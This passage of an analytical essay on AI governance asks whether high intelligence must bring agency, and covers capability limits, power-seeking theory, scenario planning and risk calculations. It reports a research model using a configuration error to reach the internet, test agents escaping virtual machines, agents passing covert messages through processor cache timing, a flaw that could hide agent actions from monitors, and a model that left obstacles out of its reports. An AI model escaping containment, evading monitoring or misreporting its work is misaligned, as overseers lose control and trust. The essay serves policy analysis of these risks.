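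One strength of this proposal is that it could work even if the bundling claim is true. People could still avoid combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence by keeping their systems narrow or less intelligent. They would give up much more than if the claim is false, since they could then have highly intelligent advisers on every subject without making them autonomous.

Adding a scaffold to a brilliant general adviser would be enough to give it all three properties. That danger is one reason to limit capability too, and *Keep the Future Human* concludes by calling for hard global limits that would keep AI's general capability at about human level. If somebody then turned an adviser into an agent, the agent would be no more capable than that. Aguirre leaves open the possibility of going further later, given strong safety guarantees and a global discussion.

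It is unclear what a human-level limit would mean now. Genewein and colleagues note that current models are already superhuman in many respects, but not general enough to count as AGI. Existing systems would already violate a limit that prohibited outperforming people at anything. A limit on average ability would allow a system that was mediocre at most things but far better than any human at breaking into computers.

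### OpenAI's pause and the release it dropped

In September 2026, OpenAI temporarily restricted the agency of its own systems after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that the pause also covered testing or running those models with tools, which OpenAI defined broadly. The models kept all their knowledge and skills but had hardly any means of acting.

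OpenAI's pause in frontier model training lasted only 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The company fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, which it disclosed later that month in a statement covered by The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

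OpenAI now trains its leading models without access to the live internet. The models can still use browsers, operate computers and write code, but only in a closed environment with stored copies of web pages, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains. Only authorised agents may communicate with one another. OpenAI plans to keep these restrictions until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not said what they would be.

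Agents this capable proved hard to restrict. OpenAI's test agents found ways to escape from virtual machines, the simulated computers that were supposed to contain them, and to pass messages by changing the data in a processor's fast memory and timing how long it took to load. The Straits Times reported that on 22 October METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

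In late September, OpenAI also dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. These are faults in how the model acted for its users, and more intelligence would not necessarily have fixed them.

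On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it presents as its model for the hardest projects (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the system card, OpenAI's description of its safety tests, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). He reports that the new model did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its behaviour as an agent, but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. OpenAI therefore released it with a weakness in much the same area that had counted against GPT-6.1.

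OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to stop training or cancel a release, or to reverse either decision. Competition also put it under pressure to reverse them. Bloomberg describes a heated battle with Anthropic for business customers, and OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 as better than Anthropic's most powerful Fable model at multi-step professional work, at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI was trying to make its agents safe enough to train and sell, so these decisions are weak evidence about whether it would ever give up agents permanently.

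### When others can build the same thing

A developer that holds back a kind of agent can keep it off the market only until someone else can build it. That may be a rival company or anyone who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters have been published. Suppose a company could sell an agent that can run a small business unattended for a month, but decides not to. If the best open models are six months behind, other people will be able to build such an agent about six months later. If they are three months behind, the decision delays the agent's availability by only about three months, even if the company withholds its own product for two years.

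The decision could give people more time if it also slowed other developers, for instance because they had been copying the company's methods or training on its model's answers. Even a short delay can help if people use it well. OpenAI found and fixed serious flaws in 11 days, though no government could pass a law on agents in that time.

Someone who has a model's weights can write a new scaffold and remove or turn up any agency slider. With some further training, they might also make the model more persistent. But they usually can't make it much more intelligent, because that takes far more computing power. They can therefore change the model's agency while its intelligence stays nearly fixed. This is the reverse of the usual worry that anyone who gets intelligence must accept the agency that comes with it.

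A government has several ways to limit what companies do at home, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. Genewein and colleagues also warn that when countries have different safety rules, development may move to wherever the rules are weakest. They consider harmonised international standards hard to achieve and perhaps unrealistic, whereas Aguirre thinks that limits would require less international cooperation than people might expect.

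How much cooperation a limit requires depends largely on how many actors can build the systems. If only a few companies can train them, and those companies keep the weights secure, the governments of a few countries could enforce a limit. Once the weights of a sufficiently capable model are public, the cooperation of almost every country matters. A coalition would therefore have the most influence before that point, when it might also have the least evidence that a limit is necessary.

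The table gives each actor's position as of late 2026, on the assumption that intelligence and agency are separable.

| Actor | Close to fixed | Levers | What can defeat them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | Rivals' products, the law, what customers want | What training rewards, which tools its products include, when to pause or release | A rival or open model with the same abilities, or a customer's own scaffold |
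| A deployer, such as a hospital | How the developer trained the model | Which product to buy, permissions, how long it runs unattended | Agents that get around permissions, or staff who approve everything |
| One government | Development abroad, weights already in circulation | Liability, licences, compulsory tests and limits for particular fields | Companies that move abroad, or fear of falling behind other states |
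| A coalition of governments | Weights already in circulation | Shared ceilings, joint pauses, common rules for developers | Members that cheat, or capable countries that stay outside |
| A user of open weights | Most of the model's intelligence | Scaffold, tools, running time and some further training | The cost of computing power, or laws that someone actually enforces |

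## How the assumption changes the range of futures

If high intelligence always brings agency with it, some futures are impossible and planners can ignore them. Suppose a planner sorts future AI systems into nine kinds, by intelligence (low, medium or high) and agency (low, medium or high). The assumption would rule out systems with high intelligence and low agency, leaving eight kinds. Bengio is trying to build a system of the excluded kind, an adviser that never acts on its own.

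The planner also needs to know what highly intelligent agents would do. An agent that only did its job would call for different precautions from one that gathered power while doing it. In his investigation of agency for Convergence Analysis, Katzke combined these two questions in a grid.

### Katzke's four futures

| | Agents seek power by default | Agents do not seek power by default |
|---|---|---|
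| **Transformative AI is agentic by default** | Do not build transformative AI | Treat AIs as collaborators |
| **Transformative AI is not agentic by default** | Do not build agents | Treat AIs as tools |

"By default" here means roughly "unless developers make a special effort to avoid it." If transformative AI is agentic by default and agents seek power by default, then building it leads to catastrophe unless something intervenes. In that case, Katzke advises against building it.

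If agents would seek power but AI can be transformative without being an agent, transformative AI may arrive as a collection of services like the one Drexler describes. In that case, the advice is not to build agents, and everyone has to follow it, because a single superintelligent agent might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If 20 developers each independently have a 5 per cent chance of building one, the chance that at least one does is about 64 per cent. Katzke therefore wants people in this future to use the services to develop defences against agents as quickly as possible.

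In the collaborators' future, AI agents are widespread but do not seek power, so other dangers from AI take priority. If agency matters for moral status, people might also have to treat AI systems as peers. In the tools' future, the main dangers come from people, such as criminals who use an obedient system to plan cyberattacks.

A government that was sure of the bundling claim would consider only the top row. It would have to choose between stopping transformative AI and living with agents, and would see no point in a policy that let AI become more intelligent but prevented agents. Katzke calls this part of his work speculative and offers it as a starting point for further research.

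### Why agents might seek power

The grid's columns depend on instrumental convergence. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that certain intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. Katzke suggests that most of these are forms of power, which he explains as having many options. In chess, a queen is more powerful than a bishop because it usually has more moves. But having more options doesn't guarantee a win, since a player with few pieces left can still checkmate the opponent.

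The philosopher Dmitri Gallow splits Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis into two claims. The first, about value, is that power and similar goals are useful for achieving a wide range of final goals. The second, about behaviour, is that superintelligent agents will pursue these instrumental goals.

As Katzke reports, Gallow shows that the claim about value is false if it is meant to cover every possible goal. Suppose an agent called Sia wants only to bring a customer a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to acquire money or improve her own mind would delay the milk. But it may be hard to give a machine exactly that goal. If Sia measures the delay in ticks of the customer's watch, she might start by smashing the watch, since any time she took after that would not count as delay.

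Gallow also considers a weaker claim, that power is more likely than chance to be useful to an agent with randomly chosen desires. He finds some truth in it. Such an agent will tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its desires and that give it more choices later.

A small example shows the preference for later choices. An agent can press a red button, which leads to outcome A, or a green one, which lets it choose between B and C. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it will press green two times out of three. With 99 outcomes behind the green button and one behind the red, it will press green 99 times out of 100. The preference is therefore stronger when one option leaves open many more outcomes than the other. Gallow adds that keeping options open is not the same as surviving or acquiring resources, though they may overlap in particular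 decisions.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives names to these differences in strength. Its definitions concern a randomly generated agent that maximises expected utility and chooses between more power and less. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose more as less, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose more, and absolutely convergent if it chooses more with probability 1. Both versions of the button example count as strict convergence, but a planner would worry far more about the second. A proof that power is strictly convergent therefore does not show that agents will seek it by default in any sense that should alarm a government.

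Katzke points out that developers will probably want AI systems to pursue the kinds of goals people have, and will train them on text that people wrote. Money, status and influence help with many human goals, so power may be more useful to these systems than to Gallow's agents, whose goals are random. But developers who can influence a system's goals can also give it narrow, short-term tasks, as Drexler recommends.

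An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it. Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" agents, which have a definite goal and a separate ability to plan for it, from "messy" ones, whose behaviour comes from a mix of habits and competing impulses. A messy agent could run a factory better than any human manager without considering whether to take over the local power station. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that these scenarios tend to assume an agent with a single goal that determines all its others. Language models, by contrast, select their replies partly at random from several plausible continuations of a conversation.

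*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) supports Gallow and extends his argument. It claims that predicting an agent's behavior from what would serve its values requires assumptions about how the agent learns and the environment it trains in. This seems right, so the choice between Katzke's columns depends largely on evidence about training. The Hugging Face attack, for example, is evidence of short-term power-seeking but not of a lasting drive to accumulate power.

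### Where the grid is too coarse

Katzke acknowledges that agency and power-seeking are matters of degree. A planner who scores agency from 0 to 100 and draws the line at 50 would put systems that score 49 and 51 in different rows and choose different strategies for them, although the systems might behave almost identically.

A system might also become more rational by itself. Katzke suggests that becoming more rational is useful for most goals, so an agent rational enough to notice this might try to improve its own reasoning repeatedly. Suppose power-seeking begins at 80 on a scale of rationality, but agents start improving themselves at 50. A developer who stops at 60 would think they had a 20-point margin, but the agent might soon reach 80 by itself. To do this, the agent must be able to reflect on its own reasoning and have an effective way to change it. Developers could prevent the agent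 from changing its reasoning by controlling who can retrain or modify the model.

Another problem is that services and agents can coexist. Carlsmith expects that if people build powerful agents, it will be in a world full of AI systems that are not agents. Those systems might help people detect and contain dangerous agents. But a highly automated economy might also help an agent that had escaped control, because the agent could use machines for work that would otherwise require human cooperation. If services did 95 per cent of the work and agents did the rest, a government would need both rules against misuse of the services and limits on the agents, and no single square of the grid includes both policies.

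The grid also leaves out a future that now looks quite likely, in which developers can separate intelligence from agency but still build agents because customers pay for them. Agency would then be the default for commercial reasons, not technical ones. In Katzke's "do not build agents" future, by contrast, there are no extra incentives to build them. A planner who put the missing future in the top row might give up on limiting agency, while one who put it in the bottom row might assume that little needed limiting. The grid would avoid this confusion if its row labels were replaced with two questions: whether developers can leave agency out, and whether they will.

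### Adding agency to other uncertainties

Each question added to a scenario plan multiplies the number of possible futures to consider. Convergence Analysis's review of scenario methods describes a study in which Hua and Belfield examined whether the European Union could enforce its competition law as AI develops. They used five parameters: which inputs matter most to AI progress, how fast that progress is, what AI can do, how many actors are developing it, and how those actors are related. The last has six possible values and the others have three each, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. Adding a yes-or-no question about whether intelligence and agency are separable would double that to 972.

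Hua and Belfield mostly considered one parameter at a time, so they assessed the law for 18 values instead of all 486 futures. The extra question would add only two more values. But this method can miss effects that depend on a combination of parameters. For example, an agreement not to build agents might hold among three companies but collapse among three hundred, and if the link were fixed, it would achieve nothing with any number of companies.

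Ten extra years before transformative AI would be especially valuable if researchers could use them to perfect a non-agentic design. If general intelligence always comes with agency, they will never find such a design, although they could still spend the time making agents safer.

Grouping makes a very large number of combinations easier to handle. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used 14 parameters, which produce 15,116,544 combinations. They asked people with knowledge of AI and its risks to rate every value of each parameter, and received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood and 42 for impact. They paired the values, averaged the two ratings in each pair, removed redundant and inconsistent pairs, and used an algorithm to sort the remaining 1,120 pairs into four groups, each containing pairs with similar scores.

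The four groups became four scenarios. In one, AI progress is slow and nations turn inward. In another, technology companies gain power faster than institutions can adapt. In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", which closely follows Drexler's model, AI systems form a widely distributed network. In "Emergence", a powerful, centralised AI improves very quickly during an arms race. Respondents gave a networked "AI ecology" a likelihood of 66 per cent and AGI 51 per cent. They rated each separately, so the figures need not add up to 100. The ratings predate the success of general language models.

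This method reduces millions of combinations to a few stories that people can discuss, but the scores are hard to interpret. Kilian and colleagues combine a 51 per cent rating for AGI with a 55 per cent rating for a competitive race to develop it, and give the pair a likelihood of 53 per cent. The chance of both happening cannot exceed the chance of either one, so it could be at most 51 per cent, and it would be about 28 per cent if the two were independent. Planners should not treat the scores as probabilities, though they may still be useful for ranking futures.

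The stories also make it hard to isolate the effect of agency. "Emergence" and "Shadow Intelligent Networks" differ in speed, politics and how widely the technology spreads, as well as in the kind of AI they describe. If a policy does well in one and badly in the other, any of those differences might be the reason.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Clarke and colleagues, instead maps causes and effects. According to Convergence Analysis, the map contains 26 parameters, each with its own sub-parameters, that affect the chance of an existential catastrophe directly or through one another. A planner can change one parameter and trace the results. If agency were a separate parameter, a planner could reduce it, hold the speed of progress constant, and see how much the chance of catastrophe fell.

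The map is therefore better suited than the stories to questions about the effect of a single intervention. But it takes a lot of work to build, and one missing connection can make it misleading. For instance, a map might show that limiting agents reduces accidents but omit that the limits could drive developers to countries with weaker rules. Katzke doubts that a simple diagram can capture events as complex and unprecedented as these.

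### Reworking Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's 2021 argument is much simpler than Clarke's map because each step depends only on the ones before it. His probabilities show how changing the assumption about agency would have affected one well-known estimate.

| What would have to happen by 2070, given the rows above | Probability |
|---|---|
| Powerful, strategically aware agents become feasible and affordable | 65% |
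| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build agents that will not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed agents seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

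Multiplying the six figures gives 5.1 per cent, which matches Carlsmith's "about 5 per cent". The result would rise to 6.4 per cent if strong incentives to build agents were certain, and fall to 2.6 per cent if the chance of such incentives were only 40 per cent.

The incentives row covers more than the bundling claim. Carlsmith counts an incentive to build agents even if buyers do not want agency for its own sake. He compares this with a world in which people want tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable. People there have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if they would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. His 80 per cent therefore covers demand for agents, the possibility that agents are the most efficient way to get other abilities, and the possibility that agency appears as a by-product. A law could reduce demand for agents, but only better training methods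 could help with the other two, and only if the link between intelligence and agency is not fixed.

Carlsmith's remaining 20 per cent comes mainly from the possibility that agency is less useful than it seems, perhaps because collections of specialised systems do most of the work. Like Drexler, he accepts that such a collection could still be an agent.

It is also too simple to change one row and leave the others alone. In a shorter version of the argument, Carlsmith drops the incentives row and lowers the 40 per cent for the difficulty of building safe agents to 35 per cent, because dangerous agents are less likely to look attractive when there is little reason to build any. These figures imply a chance of about 15 per cent where incentives are weak, since

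$$0.8 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.35$$

The shorter version gives 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or about 4.6 per cent, where 20 per cent is his estimate of the chance that such agents then cause an existential catastrophe. If the chance of strong incentives falls to 40 per cent, the 35 per cent becomes 25 per cent, and the total falls to about 3.3 per cent. Halving the chance of strong incentives therefore removes a little over a quarter of the risk. The six-step version exaggerates this reduction to half because it leaves out catastrophes that happen without strong incentives, for instance when someone builds an agent out of scientific curiosity.

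These figures are historical, and a reader who now considered the first two rows certain would get 9.9 per cent from the remaining four. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every row in 2021, his answer ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, so all the differences above are small compared with his uncertainty. The calculation is useful mainly for showing which assumptions affect one another.

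### What the choice is worth

A different calculation can show how much people might gain from a policy that limits agency. All the numbers in it are invented. Let

- p be the chance that the link is fixed, so that transformative AI must be agentic,
- q be the chance that agents would seek power, and
- L be the chance that restraint works, meaning that people keep transformative AI from being agentic if the link is not fixed.

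If the link is fixed, restraint cannot help and there will be agents. Otherwise, people will build agents only if restraint fails, which has a probability of 1 − L. If transformative AI is built, the chance of a power-seeking agent is therefore

$$q\,\big(p + (1-p)(1-L)\big)$$

Without any attempt at restraint, the chance would be q, assuming that people would build agents whenever nothing stopped them. The difference between the two, q(1 − p)L, is what the lever is worth. With q = 0.4 and L = 0.6, it works out as follows:

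| Chance that the link is fixed (p) | Risk without restraint | Risk with restraint | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.376 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

A planner who moves from 50 to 90 per cent confidence in a fixed link between intelligence and agency should therefore value restraint only a fifth as highly. But even then, restraint reduces risk by 2.4 percentage points, which could justify a policy with few drawbacks.

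The formula assumes that p, q and L are independent, but they may well not be. Perhaps agents are more likely to seek power if nobody can build intelligence without agency. Suppose the chance that they do is 0.6 if the link is fixed and 0.2 if it is not. With p at 0.5, the average is still 0.4, but restraint now reduces the risk by only 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06, half as much as before. Restraint can work only if the link is not fixed, so a planner needs to know how dangerous agents would be in that case, and the average across both cases can be misleading.

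L also depends heavily on who is acting. A coalition of governments might have a 60 per cent chance of keeping agents out, while a single company that gave them up might have only a 5 per cent chance. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.4, the coalition's decision would reduce the risk by twelve percentage points and the company's by one.

The same approach can compare restraint with preventing transformative AI altogether. If an attempt at prevention has a chance B of success, and people otherwise build agents without restraint, it removes qB of the risk whether or not the link is fixed. Prevention therefore removes more risk than restraint whenever

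$$B > (1-p)L$$

With L at 0.6, prevention is safer than trying to keep transformative AI non-agentic if its chance of success is above 30 per cent when p is 0.5, but it needs only a chance above 6 per cent when p is 0.9. As confidence in the bundling claim rises, even an attempt at prevention that is unlikely to succeed can look like the safer option. This comparison leaves out what people would lose without transformative AI, which might be a great deal.

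### Two ways to be wrong

To include those losses, suppose that transformative AI brings benefits worth 30 units, a power-seeking agent does 100 units of damage, and restraint costs 4 units whether or not it works. These figures are also invented. Keeping q at 0.4 and L at 0.6, the average results are:

| Decision | If the link is fixed | If intelligence and agency are separable |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build transformative AI | 0 | 0 |
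| Build it without restraint | −10 | −10 |
| Build it with restraint | −14 | +10 |

Suppose a government believes that the link between general intelligence and agency is fixed when it isn't. If the government can prevent transformative AI, it will do so and miss out on a result worth 10. If it cannot, and sees no point in restraint, it will end up with −10 when it could have had +10.

A government that wrongly believes it can keep agency out of AI will go ahead with restraint and get a payoff of −14. If it could have prevented transformative AI, the mistake lowers its payoff by 14 units. If others would have built it anyway, the mistake lowers its payoff by only the 4 units lost to restraint.

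For a government that can prevent transformative AI, treating a fixed link between intelligence and agency as one that policy can change is the worse error, with a loss of 14 compared with 10 for the opposite error. For a government that cannot prevent it, the opposite error is much worse, with a loss of 20 compared with 4. The first government should choose restraint only if it thinks the chance of a fixed link is below about 42 per cent. Above that, it does better not to build. The second should try restraint unless it puts that chance above about 83 per cent. Two governments could therefore agree on all the evidence about AI and still have good reasons to choose different policies.

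Finding out the truth before deciding can also be valuable. At even odds, the first government's best choice is not to build, which is worth 0. If it could learn the truth first, it would build with restraint in the half of cases where that was worth 10, for an average of 5. A conclusive answer is therefore worth 5 units to the government, which is more than it would lose through restraint.

The table leaves out how easily people would notice each error. If developers try to build a highly intelligent system without agency and fail, good tests may reveal the failure before the system does much harm. If everyone assumes that such a system is impossible, nobody will try to build one, so nobody will find out if the assumption is wrong. Meanwhile, companies will design more of their work around agents, which will make it harder to switch to non-agentic systems later. Even a government that thinks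 non-agentic systems are probably impossible therefore has a reason to fund some work on them.

### What experts believe

Governments that wanted an estimate of p might ask experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey on a closely related subject. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 took part. Of those who answered, 37 per cent agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives", and 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs.

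Field found that answers tended to form two clusters and named them "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". In the first, people who expected AI to be a tool were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that someone can always switch off a badly behaved AI. In the second, people expected AI to have drives for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

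On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry respondents rated the statement about tools 3.50 on average, academics 3.09 and safety researchers 2.57. The groups differed less about self-preservation, with averages of 3.36, 3.35 and 3.71 respectively. Safety researchers made up only about 9 per cent of the sample, and most of them came from a fellowship programme that Field also belonged to, so their averages are weak evidence of what safety researchers in general think.

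Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (The survey's abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who had heard of it.) Among people familiar with the concept, 29 per cent expected AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Field had respondents read short articles partway through the survey, with no clear effect on their opinions, though one short article is a weak test.

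None of this gives a value for p. An expert who thinks machines cannot have goals and one who thinks governments will ban agents might both expect AIs to be tools, and the survey would record the same answer for both. The statement about self-preservation is closer to the bundling claim, but it also concerns power-seeking, which the calculation above treats separately as q. One respondent addressed the link directly, writing in a free-text answer that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal", meaning that either can vary without the other, but Field did not ask the other respondents whether they agreed.

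The split also makes the average expert opinion a poor guide to policy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses Field's clusters to describe one group of experts who see AI as a controllable tool and put the chance of catastrophe low, and another who see it as an uncontrollable agent and put the chance high. If half of them put it at 2 per cent and half at 60 per cent, the average is 31 per cent, which none of them believes. A planner would learn more by asking both groups whether a determined developer could build a highly intelligent system without agency, and what evidence would change their minds.
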